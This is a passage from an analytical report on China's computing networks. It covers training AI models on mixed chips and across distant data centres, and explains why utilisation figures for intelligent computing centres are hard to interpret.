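| 1,024 | 4 | 77.5% | 104.3% |

Results above 100% are possible because the chips did different work in the mixed run. In the separate runs, chips with little memory lost time recalculating results or offloading work. In the mixed run, the stages that needed the most memory went to other chips, so the chips with little memory could work faster.

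Processing more examples at each step doesn't necessarily make a model learn proportionally faster, though, and a developer may have good reasons to keep the batch small. With a small batch, the loss is 10% for three kinds of chip and 23% for four. These results are respectable, but the chips were connected by a fast data-centre network.

In another test, with 1,408 chips of two kinds, dividing the layers equally made each step 26% longer than H2's division did. Sending data through ordinary processors made each step only 10% longer, so at this scale how the layers were divided mattered more than the speed of the connection.

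Wang and colleagues tested fewer machines but included Nvidia's. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia A800 server and one from another maker, and each step took 7.6% longer than on two Nvidia servers. With two servers of each kind, throughput was 56% higher than on the two Nvidia servers alone, but only about 80% of the two pairs' combined throughput when run separately. Doubling the mixed cluster to eight servers raised throughput by at most 51%.

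Outside China, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs*, trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a mix of AMD and Nvidia chips at up to 98% of the throughput of an all-Nvidia system. This suggests that different makers' chips can work together well when they are similar in speed and the model is small. It is weaker evidence about training a model more than ten times as large on four very different chips.

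MIIT's list of technologies sets targets for the end of 2026. Developers of the system that orchestrates tasks across mixed chips should bring at least five centres under unified management and create at least six algorithms for scheduling across them. Another item calls for AI computing centres in at least five hubs, support for at least three kinds of chip, and parallel training on 10,000 cards.

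The wording does not require the 10,000 cards to be of different kinds, so a system could support three kinds of chip but train each model on only one. The clearest target for a mixed cluster is much smaller, at over 1,000 cards, and is for running finished models rather than training them.

Mixed hardware may work well for running models because reading a user's prompt mainly needs fast arithmetic, while generating the reply depends more on memory, so engineers can give the two tasks to different chips. When Wang and colleagues split the tasks between an Nvidia chip and one from another maker, throughput was 33% lower than with two Nvidia chips, mostly because the other maker's chip was slower.

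### Why rated capacity does not add up

A chip reaches its rated speed only if its memory can supply data fast enough. The Ascend 910A can read 1.2 terabytes a second from memory, so according to *SGEMM-cube* a program has to do about 213 operations on each byte to run the chip at its rated speed. The figure for an A100 is 153. If a program does only 100 operations per byte, the Ascend chip can reach at most 120 TFLOPS and the A100 204. The Ascend chip's rated speed is 82% of the A100's, but its maximum speed on this program is 59% of the A100's.

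Even a cluster with only one kind of chip runs well below its maximum speed. Ao and colleagues trained a language model on 512 Nvidia V100s at 48.65% of the chips' maximum speed, which they considered a good result.

Mixing chips in one job adds a further loss. Suppose a network has 100 PFLOPS of a chip that achieves half its rated speed on a certain model, and 100 PFLOPS of another that achieves a quarter. In separate jobs they would deliver 50 and 25 PFLOPS, or 75 in total. If one large training run used both and lost 23%, as in H2's test with four kinds of chip, it would get about 58. A cluster with the same total rating but only the better chip would give that run 100, if it stayed as efficient at the larger size.

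It can therefore be better to leave some chips out of a job. Based on the speeds that Tang and colleagues report, their 768 chips of three kinds processed about 75,000 tokens a second with the smaller batch. Adding 256 of the top-rated chips, a third more, raised this by 13% to about 84,500. In a separate job, those 256 chips could process about 25,500 tokens a second. Running two jobs would therefore have got more work from all 1,024 chips, unless one job was urgent or needed the additional memory.

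Someone planning to train a large model most needs to know the size of the largest group of matching chips that is free at the same time on one fast network. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (Zhang and Liao, 2026) describes allocating identical chips as a counting problem and allocating different ones as a matching problem. The 1.45 million PFLOPS on Peng Cheng Laboratory's test platform is a total, which could include several groups big enough for a leading AI model or many small ones that suit only smaller jobs.

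## Can one model be trained across distant centres?

If no centre has enough matching chips free to train a large model, a developer can try to train it at several centres at once. Engineers have shown that this works over very fast links. In the largest Chinese trials with published results, 1,024 GPUs shared one job over as much as 500 kilometres of fibre, and the operator reported that training was less than 5% slower than at a single site. Over slow links, engineers have to change how the model trains, and it may then learn less from the same text.

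### What the sites send each other

In data parallelism, every site has a full copy of the model and works on different examples. At the end of each step the sites combine their gradients, so each sends one number for every parameter. For a 70-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per number, each site sends 140 gigabytes per step.

In pipeline parallelism, each site holds a successive group of the model's layers. It sends its results for each micro-batch, a small part of the batch, to the next site, and gradients later return the other way. The size of each message depends on the length of the text and the width of the layers, not on the number of parameters. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at about 64 megabytes for layers like those of Meta's Llama 3 70B. A training step with 16 parallel pipelines and 16 micro-batches in each would send about 16 gigabytes across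 the link in each direction, less than an eighth of what data parallelism would send.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across several chips. The chips must combine their partial results at every layer, for every micro-batch, so engineers usually keep this traffic inside one server.

| Method | What crosses the link | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A gradient for every parameter | Once per step |
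| Pipeline parallelism | Results and gradients at one boundary between layers | Twice per micro-batch |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results from inside each layer | At least twice per layer for every micro-batch |

Large systems combine all three, and the engineers choose which kind of traffic travels between cities. Chen, Kubicek and colleagues simulated training the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 across two sites. When the link carried 32 Gbit/s, sending pipeline traffic over it was up to three times as fast as sending data-parallel traffic. The difference almost disappeared above about 8,000 Gbit/s.

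### Delay, bandwidth and lost packets

With tensor parallelism, a model with 80 layers needs at least 160 exchanges for each micro-batch. Over 1,000 kilometres of fibre, each exchange takes at least 5 milliseconds, so the chips would wait at least 0.8 seconds, even with unlimited bandwidth. A pipeline with one boundary between the two sites crosses the link only twice, which takes 10 milliseconds.

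Bandwidth matters far more than delay for data parallelism. The table shows how long a site needs to send the 140 gigabytes of gradients, assuming no other traffic on the link. The last column divides that time by 500, for sites that exchange results only once every 500 steps.

| Link speed | One exchange | Average per step, with one exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 170 Mbit/s | 1.8 hours | 13 seconds |
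| 100 Gbit/s | 11 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 3.2 Tbit/s | 0.35 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |

Exchanging results between centres at every training step is far too slow at 170 Mbit/s. Even at 100 Gbit/s, the speed of one channel on the experimental network CENI, the exchange could double the length of a step that takes 11 seconds to compute.

Lost packets can slow down a fast link. Training clusters commonly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes data straight into another machine's memory without occupying its processor. RDMA works best when every packet arrives in order. *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, explains that a packet out of sequence makes the receiver report an error, which can cause a lot of resending.

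Distance makes this worse because more data is in transit at any moment. On a 2,000-kilometre route at 100 Gbit/s, the sender transmits another 250 megabytes before an error report can reach it.

Purple Mountain's solution is a gateway at each site. The near gateway confirms packets to the sending server at once and keeps copies until the far side has received them, so it can resend any missing packets itself. Another option is a network that doesn't drop packets, with large buffers and signals that make senders pause.

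### Nebula-I, the laboratory's early test

Peng Cheng Laboratory and Baidu tried training across sites in 2022, the year C2NET launched. *Nebula-I* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments over ordinary long-distance links, which carried at most 170 and 60 Mbit/s.

The larger experiment used 8 Nvidia V100 GPUs at Baidu and 64 Ascend 910 chips at the laboratory to train a language model with 550 million parameters. Sending its full set of gradients at 170 Mbit/s would take about 52 seconds per step, so the researchers chose a design that didn't require sending any. A smaller model on the GPUs replaced some words in a text with words it predicted, and the larger model, on the Ascend chips, learned to spot the replacements.

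Only token IDs, the numbers that stand for words, and a small signal to keep the two sides in step had to cross the link. At 4 bytes per token, a batch of 2,048 texts of up to 512 tokens each is about 4 megabytes, which takes 0.2 seconds to send.

This pooled chips from two makers across two sites, but unlike most large language models, the model could be split at a point where almost no data had to pass between the parts.

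To measure how much distance slows training, the researchers used V100s at both sites and got 85% of the throughput of a single site. They don't report the same comparison for the Ascend chips. When they increased the number of Ascend chips from 8 to 64, the mixed system ran 4.34 times as fast, so each chip did just over half as much work in the same time.

The finished model averaged 82.2% on a test of reasoning in 15 languages, against 82.0% for the best earlier model in the comparison. This is weak evidence about training across distant centres, because the main training run used 64 Nvidia A100s in one cluster. To check whether a model could keep learning across sites, the researchers trained it for 88,000 steps at one site and then for 2,000 steps on V100s at two sites. The switch to two sites caused no visible harm, but it covered only about 2% of the training.

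In the second experiment, over the 60 Mbit/s link, Xiang and colleagues adapted existing language models for translation. One site encoded the Spanish text and the other produced the English. The heaviest compression cut the time per step from 4.42 seconds to 0.86 seconds, but it also lowered the translation score from 43.2 to 39.0. Milder compression, started only after several thousand steps, avoided this loss. They concluded that training a general model across cloud clusters was still a huge challenge.

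### Keeping a pipeline busy

A delay between sites can slow a pipeline by much more than the delay itself. In the usual schedule, each stage alternates between starting a new micro-batch and finishing an old one. If the old one's gradients are late because they come from another city, the stage stops, and the stages that depend on it soon stop too, leaving idle gaps that engineers call "bubbles".

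*GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the bubbles by starting extra micro-batches early, so that a stage has other work while it waits. According to its model, each extra micro-batch hides a delay equal to half the combined time of one forward and one backward pass. If those passes take 40 and 80 milliseconds, each extra micro-batch hides 60 milliseconds, the time light takes to travel through 12,000 kilometres of fibre. The drawback is that the chip needs more memory, because it has to store the intermediate results of every micro-batch it has started.

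GeoPipe was tested on 64 Ascend 910B chips in three data centres, connected by 120 kilometres of fibre with a total link speed of 3.2 Tbit/s. Tensor parallelism stayed inside each server, and only pipeline traffic travelled between the data centres. On versions of Llama 2 with 13 and 72 billion parameters, GeoPipe cut the share of time chips spent idle in pipeline bubbles by up to 78.91%.

The time per step improved by only about 9.1%. Both figures make sense if bubbles took up about 11% of the time before and 2% afterwards. The comparison is with an ordinary schedule on the same three sites, so it doesn't show how much slower GeoPipe is than training at a single site.

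The links were also unusually fast, providing 50 Gbit/s for each chip. They were almost 19,000 times as fast as the better link in Nebula-I. Distance adds only 0.6 milliseconds of delay over 120 kilometres.

CrossPipe, from ETH Zürich, tests longer delays, but only by simulating them inside one supercomputer. The software calculates the best order of work for a given delay, bandwidth and memory. It cut training time by up to 33.6% compared with ordinary schedules. Part of this gain came from sending messages in a better order. When the ordinary schedules had the same improvement, CrossPipe's largest reduction in training time was 21.9%.

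The results suggest that bandwidth is a harder problem than delay. Chen, Kubicek and colleagues gave CrossPipe twice the usual memory for intermediate results and twice the batch size. With a one-way delay of 76 milliseconds and the equivalent of roughly 840 Gbit/s, a micro-batch took 6% longer than with no delay. With the same delay but only 105 Gbit/s, it took 34% longer. That delay corresponds to about 15,000 kilometres of fibre, so distance within China need not prevent pipeline training if the links have enough bandwidth.

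### Exchanging results less often

When fast links are not available, sites can use local-step training, in which each one makes many updates alone before they exchange results. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google researchers developed. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes how it works. All the sites start with the same parameters, θ. Each trains its own copy for *H* steps on different data and ends with slightly different parameters, θ*ₘ*. The *M* sites then calculate their average change:

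Δ = (1/*M*) × Σ*ₘ* (θ − θ*ₘ*)

An "outer" optimiser treats this average as a gradient and updates the shared model, and the next round begins. It also uses momentum, so each update continues partly in the direction of earlier ones.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and ends at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other. The average decrease is 0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. With the usual DiLoCo settings (a learning rate of 0.7 and momentum of 0.9), the first outer update moves the parameter further, to about 0.89. According to the Google paper, such updates produce much better models than plain averaging.

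If a step takes *C* seconds to compute and an exchange takes *E* seconds, ordinary data parallelism needs *C* + *E* seconds per step when the two don't overlap. Local-step training, which exchanges once every *H* steps, needs an average of *C* + *E*/*H*. With 10 seconds of computing per step, a 70-billion-parameter model on a 170 Mbit/s link would need 1.8 hours per step with ordinary training and 23 seconds with 500 local steps between exchanges. Even with local steps, training would take more than twice as long as the computing alone.

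A larger *H* saves more time but lets the copies drift further apart. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn in *DreamDDP* that this drift can slow learning and produce a worse model.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but not the peak, because all the sites still send their whole models at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. DreamDDP similarly divides the model by layer, and on 32 GPUs its steps were 1.5 to 3.9 times as fast as those of the leading alternatives.

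In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, one slow or broken site can hold up all the others. Decoupled DiLoCo removes this problem with a central program that collects updates from whichever sites are ready, as long as there are enough. The program gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more text. A site that stops for repairs picks up the latest version of the model when it returns.

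Google's researchers tested the method by simulating chip failures. In a simulated system of 2.4 million chips, training with 16 decoupled groups did useful work 86% of the time, compared with 40% for ordinary training that could shrink to avoid broken chips. The physical experiments used on the order of a thousand chips.

The method has also worked between real sites. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and that the model matched single-site training on standard tests. Sending a full copy of such a model, which is 24 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter, takes 38 to 96 seconds at those speeds.

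Training works less well across sites with unequal chips unless engineers adjust the workload. Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *GeoMesh*, ran standard DiLoCo on four different Nvidia GPUs with links slowed to between 580 and 940 Mbit/s. The fastest GPU was idle for 86.7% of the time, with 20.9% spent waiting for slower GPUs and 65.8% waiting for the network. An asynchronous method avoided much of the waiting for slower GPUs, but some of its updates were out of date when they arrived, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 11.7% higher.

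GeoMesh gives faster GPUs more local steps and larger batches. It also sends little more than the direction of each parameter's change, up or down, which takes one bit instead of 32. The system reached the same perplexity in about a third of the time. But the model had only 150 million parameters, and all four GPUs were in one place, so it is unclear how well this compression would work for a large model.

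### One model on three supercomputers

*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic public test of local-step training on mismatched machines. The team trained one 600-million-parameter model on three supercomputers up to 7,400 kilometres apart: Snellius in the Netherlands, which has Nvidia chips, and LUMI in Finland and Frontier in the United States, which have AMD chips.

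After 20,000 steps, the model had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained on Snellius alone with the same amount of text and number of steps. This is a large gap, especially as LUMI and Frontier dropped out partway and Snellius finished the run alone.

A run on just Snellius and LUMI did worse, with a perplexity of 37.5. It took 19 hours 48 minutes, against 5 hours 41 minutes on Snellius alone, so adding LUMI made training take more than three times as long. This was probably partly because Snellius, the faster site, had to wait for LUMI. In one test with equal batches, Snellius was idle for 75% of the computing phase. Giving it five times as much work per step cut this to 8%.

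Palanciyan and colleagues put the overhead of exchanging and saving the model at about 6%, but they measured this in a separate test with both participants on LUMI and 1,000 local steps between exchanges. With 100 local steps, the system's standard setting, the overhead was 32%, because each exchange took nearly two minutes however many steps came before it. The perplexity of 34.7 was not achieved in the same run as the 6% overhead.

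These results are much less encouraging than Google's. The experiments differ in too many ways, including model size and link quality, to identify the cause. The supercomputer team also made its comparison strict by matching the text, the number of steps and the combined batch. The team notes that training at several sites beat training at a single site in an earlier project, Photon, but that the Photon sites took about eight times as many steps.

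The system was much better at coping with interruptions. Over almost 24 hours, sites left the run four times. A coordinator assigned the training text in blocks and took them back when a site disappeared. It reclaimed 1.2% of the blocks, and the run neither lost nor repeated any. Palanciyan and colleagues describe the value of such training as operational rather than competitive. It lets researchers with small allocations on several machines combine them for a run that no single allocation could support.

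### The largest trials

China Telecom has published the largest Chinese trials. In the first, 1,024 GPUs trained a 175-billion-parameter model over 120 kilometres of fibre (Developing Telecoms, *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*). A later trial used the same number of GPUs over 500 kilometres (Developing Telecoms, *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*).

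| Trial | Distance | Chips | Model size (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom, first trial | 120 km | 1,024 GPUs | 175 billion | Over 95% of single-site speed |
| China Telecom, later trial | 500 km of looped fibre | 1,024 GPUs | 177 billion | 97–99% of single-site speed |
| GeoPipe | 120 km | 64 Ascend 910B | 13 and 72 billion | Steps about 9% faster than with an ordinary schedule |
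| Purple Mountain Laboratories | Over 2,000 km | 24 Nvidia H20 | 101 billion | 89–98% of single-site speed |
| Three supercomputers | Up to 7,400 km | Nvidia and AMD | 0.6 billion | Perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 on one site |

The later China Telecom trial connected sites in Wuqing, a district of Tianjin, and Yinghai, in neighbouring Beijing, with 500 kilometres of fibre. The sites were closer together than that, but the engineers looped the fibre to lengthen the path. This is a fair test of delay and signal quality, but it is less informative about the cost and reliability of a link that crosses several provinces and carries other customers' traffic.

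The link carried 3.2 Tbit/s, one thirty-second of the server-side bandwidth. That is about 3 Gbit/s per GPU, far less than in GeoPipe, which makes the small loss of speed impressive. At the same bandwidth per chip, 100,000 chips would need about 310 Tbit/s. The requirement could be lower with data parallelism, because the size of the gradients depends on the model, not the number of chips.

The journal article *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) supports the company's claims, reporting a 3% loss with 1,024 GPUs in two data centres 120 kilometres apart. The researchers changed how chips combine gradients to keep more traffic inside each data centre, and gave priority to the most urgent packets. They work for China Telecom and Huawei, so this is not an independent check, but the method is plausible and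 the result fits the theory.

The Purple Mountain test covered a longer distance with far fewer chips. 周 and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model on 24 GPUs in two clusters, which they labelled Qingyang and Hangzhou, connected by more than 2,000 kilometres of fibre. The basic system ran at 88.75% of its single-site speed. Sending data during computation raised this to 94.26%. In a separate comparison with a batch about four times as large, the figure was almost 98%, because the fixed overhead was a smaller share of each step.

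In tests, competing traffic on the link cut training speed by 60%, but by less than 3% when capacity was reserved for the training job. On a 400 Mbit/s link, training speed fell by 63%. If the layers were as wide as in the standard version of the model, each micro-batch would require sending about 268 megabytes between centres, which would take more than 5 seconds at 400 Mbit/s.

Gizmodo (2025) reported in December that China had launched a computing pool about 2,000 kilometres wide that achieved 98% of the efficiency of a single centre. The pool runs on CENI, the network that carried the telescope data. The distance and efficiency match those in the Purple Mountain test. If that test is the source, the 98% was measured on 24 GPUs with a large batch, not on dozens of computing centres working on one model.

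周 and colleagues mention a trial in which Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, China Telecom and China Unicom trained a model on different makers' chips across 1,500 kilometres. They complain that organisations announce many such results but rarely disclose the details.

Leading laboratories outside China disclose even less about their training across data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, and Google trained Gemini 1.5, in more than one data centre. Both were leading commercial models, so this is strong evidence that training at several sites can work at the frontier. But the distances between the sites are not public, and training across one campus is much easier than training across provinces. According to the same paper, electricity shortages at single sites are likely to make multi-site training more common.

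Nvidia says that its training software, NeMo Framework, has supported training across several data centres since version 25.02, and gives limits on power, cooling and space as the reasons. *DreamDDP* describes INTELLECT-1, which uses local steps, as the first 10-billion-parameter language model trained in a decentralised way. INTELLECT-1 is less than a tenth the size of the models in the China Telecom trials, which had much better links.

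### Starting a job at several owners' centres

Apart from the Purple Mountain test, these Chinese trials mostly relied on engineers to set up each run by hand. A network for ordinary customers would have to find chips at several centres and start them all together. Suppose one job holds chips in Qingyang while waiting for chips in Hangzhou, and another holds those Hangzhou chips while waiting for the ones in Qingyang. Neither job can start, and both sets of chips are idle.

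周 and colleagues propose a shared queue that sets the order in which each centre runs the jobs. A job would displace less important work only when all the centres it needs were ready to make room for it. If one centre later had to stop its part of the job, the others would release their chips too.

They tried part of this in their test. The scheduler proposed using two clusters, but another user took some of the chips before the job began. The job could start only after the scheduler removed that user's work. This is acceptable in a laboratory, but a commercial centre would be reluctant to remove its own customer's work.

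According to the white paper, developers of large general models are unlikely to be the main users of such a service, because they would rather use one site, or at most a few nearby sites with the same chips. The paper identifies a better market among companies that want to adapt an existing model to their own data, a job that might need a few dozen cards for three days. Many centres could provide that many cards on their own, so distance would matter mostly when the free cards were spread across several centres.

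### Reinforcement learning across sites

Some training after the first stage is much easier to divide between centres. In reinforcement learning, a language model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. One centre can produce the answers while another does the training. The training centre has to send new parameters once per round, and the other centre sends back mostly text, which takes up little space.

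*StreamRL* (2025) describes a test in which Nvidia H800s trained a 7-billion-parameter model while 32 H20s in a separate cloud cluster generated the answers used for training. The H20 is slower at arithmetic but cheaper for generating answers, so the system did 23% to 31% more work for the same hardware cost than when everything ran in one data centre. This is a rare case in which using different chips at different sites is an advantage.

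The developers also estimate that sending a 72-billion-parameter model over an 80 Gbit/s link would take less than 10 seconds, or under 2% of a round. They may have assumed a more compact number format, because at 2 bytes per parameter the transfer should take about 14 seconds, which is still less than 3% of the same round.

If every machine in the second centre fetches its own copy of the parameters, the link becomes crowded. In a test for *TensorHub* (2026), each GPU waited 7.8 seconds for new parameters when all of them fetched over the link. When one pair of GPUs fetched the parameters and the rest copied them locally, only that pair waited for the long-distance transfer, for 2.5 seconds. The trainer still needs a cluster with fast internal connections, but the chips that produce the answers can be in another city.

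## How much of the connected capacity is used, and what holds sharing back?

Networking computing centres reduces waste only if some centres have idle chips that other centres' customers could use. In July 2025 Reuters (2025) put the utilisation of China's data centres at around 20% to 30%, citing four sources, and reported that the government wanted a state-run cloud service to sell the surplus. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), which summarises an investigation by MIT Technology Review, cited Chinese news reports that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. Demand has since grown so fast that some companies can't get enough chips, but the utilisation figures most often quoted in 2026 are still only 30% to 40%.

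### What the utilisation figures measure

These figures are hard to compare because "utilisation" can mean at least four things:

- Rack occupancy is the share of a data centre's racks that hold servers.
- The rented share is the share of chip time that customers have paid for.
- Busy time is the share of the time that chips are running a program.
- Achieved operations are the calculations that chips carry out, as a share of their rated maximum.

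Suppose a customer rents a chip for a month and runs programs on it half the time, at 60% of its rated speed. The chip's utilisation is 100% measured by rented time, 50% by busy time and 30% by operations performed.

The last of these matches an estimate by Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud, reported in 科技四少's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026). Zhang multiplied an average efficiency of 0.6 (how fast the chips run) by an average load of 0.5 (how full they are) to get 30%. 科技四少 concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing is wasted. This overstates the waste, because even well-run training jobs stay far below a chip's rated speed. Better scheduling can fill idle hours but does little for slow programs, so on Zhang's figures even a full load would raise utilisation only to 60%.

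The most quoted utilisation figure, 36.8%, comes from CAICT, MIIT's research academy. According to 赛格大道 (2026), in *全国500座智算中心*, centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours (one AI chip for one hour) of intelligent computing in 2025, and customers used 1.4 billion. The article does not explain whether "used" means rented or busy.

The 36.8% figure probably covers only part of the country's capacity, although commentators treat it as the national rate. Supplying 3.8 billion card-hours takes about 434,000 chips running all year. China had 788 EFLOPS of intelligent computing in mid-2025, equal to about 2.5 million Nvidia A100s, and twice as much by December. 434,000 chips could provide even the mid-year total only if they were, on average, nearly six times as fast as an A100. The 36.8% figure may cover only chips that centres offer to outside customers. If so, it leaves out the clusters that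 internet companies built for themselves, which are probably much busier.

An hour on any card also counts as one card-hour, however fast or slow the card is. In *DeepSeek行业大模型算力网加速应用生态白皮书* (侯, 张 and colleagues, 2025), Purple Mountain Laboratories estimated how many users an eight-card server could handle at once if each received 15 tokens a second from a 32-billion-parameter model. Eight Nvidia H20s could serve 250 users, and eight of the best Chinese cards could serve 256. Eight of another Chinese card could serve nine, and eight of the worst could not serve one. The cards ran different software versions, which may explain some of the difference. If the idle cards are mostly the slow ones, less useful computing is going to waste than 36.8% suggests.

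Fang Lei, head of the cloud company 九章云极, told China Securities Journal that, apart from developers of foundation models, most customers rarely use more than 20% of their GPU capacity for a single business purpose. He compared this to renting a car for a month and driving it for two or three days. Fang's company charges for the computing a customer uses instead of for time, so he benefits if ordinary rentals look wasteful. His claim about customers is still plausible, because one company's needs can vary greatly from hour to hour, but it doesn't show how much of a computing centre's capacity is used.

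Xia Lixue, chief executive of 无问芯穹, told the same newspaper that average utilisation at intelligent computing centres was below 60%. He didn't define utilisation, and his company sells software that makes mixed chips usable.

| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Utilisation, undefined | Reuters |
| 36.8% | Card-hours used, as a share of those supplied | 赛格大道, citing CAICT |
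| About 30% | Achieved operations | 科技四少, citing Tencent Cloud |
| Below 60% | Average for centres, undefined | China Securities Journal, quoting Xia |
| Rarely above 20% | Customers' use of GPUs for one purpose | China Securities Journal, quoting Fang |

The Star's *Tech war* (2024) cites a government research centre's finding that privately held servers used less than 5% of their general-purpose processors' capacity, but this is little evidence of how heavily AI chips are used.

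### Demand in 2026

AI models in China processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to CAICT. The last increase was 40% in about three months, while the country's intelligent computing capacity grew by 18%. The number of tokens is only a rough guide to demand for chips, because a small model needs much less computing per token than a large one.

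Statements from large companies also suggest that supply is tight. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said on an earnings call that almost no card in the company's cloud servers was idle. Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that the company had never had quite enough computing power and that no chipmaker he dealt with could meet the market's needs. Both companies want investors to believe that demand is strong. But Economic Daily's *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026) reports that an unnamed leading model developer stopped accepting new subscribers because it was close to the limit of its computing capacity, and a company is unlikely to turn away paying customers just to make demand look strong.

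Chip production is one limit. 赛格大道 estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year on its most advanced lines, while demand for Chinese AI chips exceeds 4.2 million, so large companies also rent computing abroad. In the Malaysian state of Johor, Chinese money accounts for a third of the $49 billion invested in computing.

The overall shortage is difficult to measure. 郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, puts it at about 17%, comparing China's capacity of 2,185 EFLOPS in June with an estimated 2026 demand for high-end computing of about 2,577 EFLOPS. This sets mid-year capacity against full-year demand. It also counts every installed chip as high-end, including those nobody wants, so the shortage of high-end chips could be much worse.

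### Why idle chips don't end the shortage

National averages hide large differences between centres. 科技四少 reports utilisation of 90% to 95% at the leading platforms and 20% to 30% at many small and medium-sized centres.

The make of chip explains part of the difference. According to 郭, centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips can't meet demand, while most centres with less popular brands are idle. Some high-end cards are so scarce that they are still worth 70% of their original price after five years. A customer who needs those cards gains little from a discount on a brand that can't run the same software.

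郭 also finds large differences by size and owner. Clusters of 10,000 cards generally have over 70% of their racks occupied, but their server utilisation is 25% to 40%. Among centres with thousands of cards, the best reach 60% to 85%, while most state-owned and western ones reach only 25% to 45%. Telecom companies are profitable overall. Small centres, traditional data centres and platforms owned by local governments account for most of the idle capacity.

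Some owners built capacity for customers who then changed their plans. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, companies announced more than 500 data centre projects between late 2023 and early 2024, when many firms expected to train their own models. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could use, most firms adapted those instead. Of the 144 companies that registered language models in 2024, only about 10% were still investing heavily in large-scale training when the article appeared.

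Demand has since grown mostly for running models, which often means many small requests. 大公国际, a credit-rating agency, says demand has two peaks, one for large training jobs and one for small, scattered jobs. A centre with 500 older cards may be too small for the large jobs and too expensive or badly located for the small ones.

Poor operation can also leave good hardware idle. Economic Daily describes a centre whose staff didn't understand its chips' software. Utilisation stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers came to tune the system, then rose above 80%. A national scheduler could have sent this centre more jobs, but they would have run badly.

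By contrast, a centre with known customers can fill up without a national scheduler. The director of the Weiqiao Guoke centre told Economic Daily that its utilisation was close to 100%. The centre trains and runs industrial models and supports research on new materials.

Computing capacity is also distributed differently from demand. In June 2026 western China had 32.6% of the country's intelligent computing capacity but, by a market estimate that 郭 cites, only 11% of the demand. The east had 55.9% of the capacity and 74% of the demand. If national supply and demand were equal, other regions would have to use about 470 EFLOPS of western capacity, or 21.6% of the national total, to meet their demand.

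郭 blames part of this imbalance on network delay, which can reach 100 milliseconds between some regions and Shanghai. That is too long for tasks such as controlling vehicles, but chatbots can tolerate it. 侯 and colleagues give an example of a service standard that allows two seconds before the first token of a reply.

Limited bandwidth may be a bigger problem. Xinwen Lianbo's *A Rapidly Expanding Computing Network Set to Create Millions of Jobs* (2026) reports that fibre links between east and west are struggling to keep up with growth in computing capacity. The new cables that telecom companies are laying along high-speed railways have 16 times the transmission capacity of the previous generation.

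### How much work has moved between centres

The strongest claim for the benefits of scheduling comes from Cao Zhiguang of Sugon. In July 2026 Guiyang Daily reported him as saying that coordinating centres and shifting work away from busy periods had raised use of the whole network's resources from under 50% to full load. Cao did not define utilisation or say how long the change took, and his company supplies machines to the network. The growth in AI use could also have filled many of those machines without a scheduler. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare centres that joined with similar centres that didn't.

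The National Supercomputing Internet, whose core node Cao was describing, makes a more modest claim. Huanqiu reports that it dispatched about 10 billion core-hours in 2024 and that utilisation at its member centres rose by an average of 40%. Starting from 50%, for example, that would be a rise to 70% if the 40% is relative, or to 90% if it is in percentage points.

Ten billion core-hours would keep about 1.1 million processor cores busy for a year, so people evidently use the network on a large scale. A core is one of several processing units in an ordinary processor, so the figure can't be converted into AI card-hours. It may also include jobs that ran in the user's own province. But the average user uses about three centres at a time, which suggests that at least some jobs run elsewhere.

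MIIT's platform publishes no comparable figure. Economic Daily reports that by October 2026 it had more than 200 suppliers, over 300 AI models and billions of monitoring records. None of these numbers measures how many card-hours customers in one region bought from centres in another.

Some evidence comes from individual owners. 立昂云数据, which runs a data centre near Chengdu, told Guiyang Daily that it had joined the western scheduling platform of 中国算力网 (C2NET). The company has listed about 10,000 PFLOPS there, and its general manager said the platform sent idle computing capacity from many places to users who needed it. He did not say how many jobs this involved.

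Hou and colleagues describe one such job. A dental software company in Nanjing had chips that could run a 70-billion-parameter model but not adapt it to the company's data. Purple Mountain's platform sent 15 gigabytes of training data to a centre in Suzhou, a city in neighbouring Anhui province. The transfer took about 10 seconds and the training took 5 hours 40 minutes. On test questions, the similarity between the model's answers and the correct ones rose from 8% to 75%.

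This is good evidence that sending a job to another province can help an ordinary company, but it is only one case, and the laboratory that developed the platform chose it.

### What discourages owners and customers

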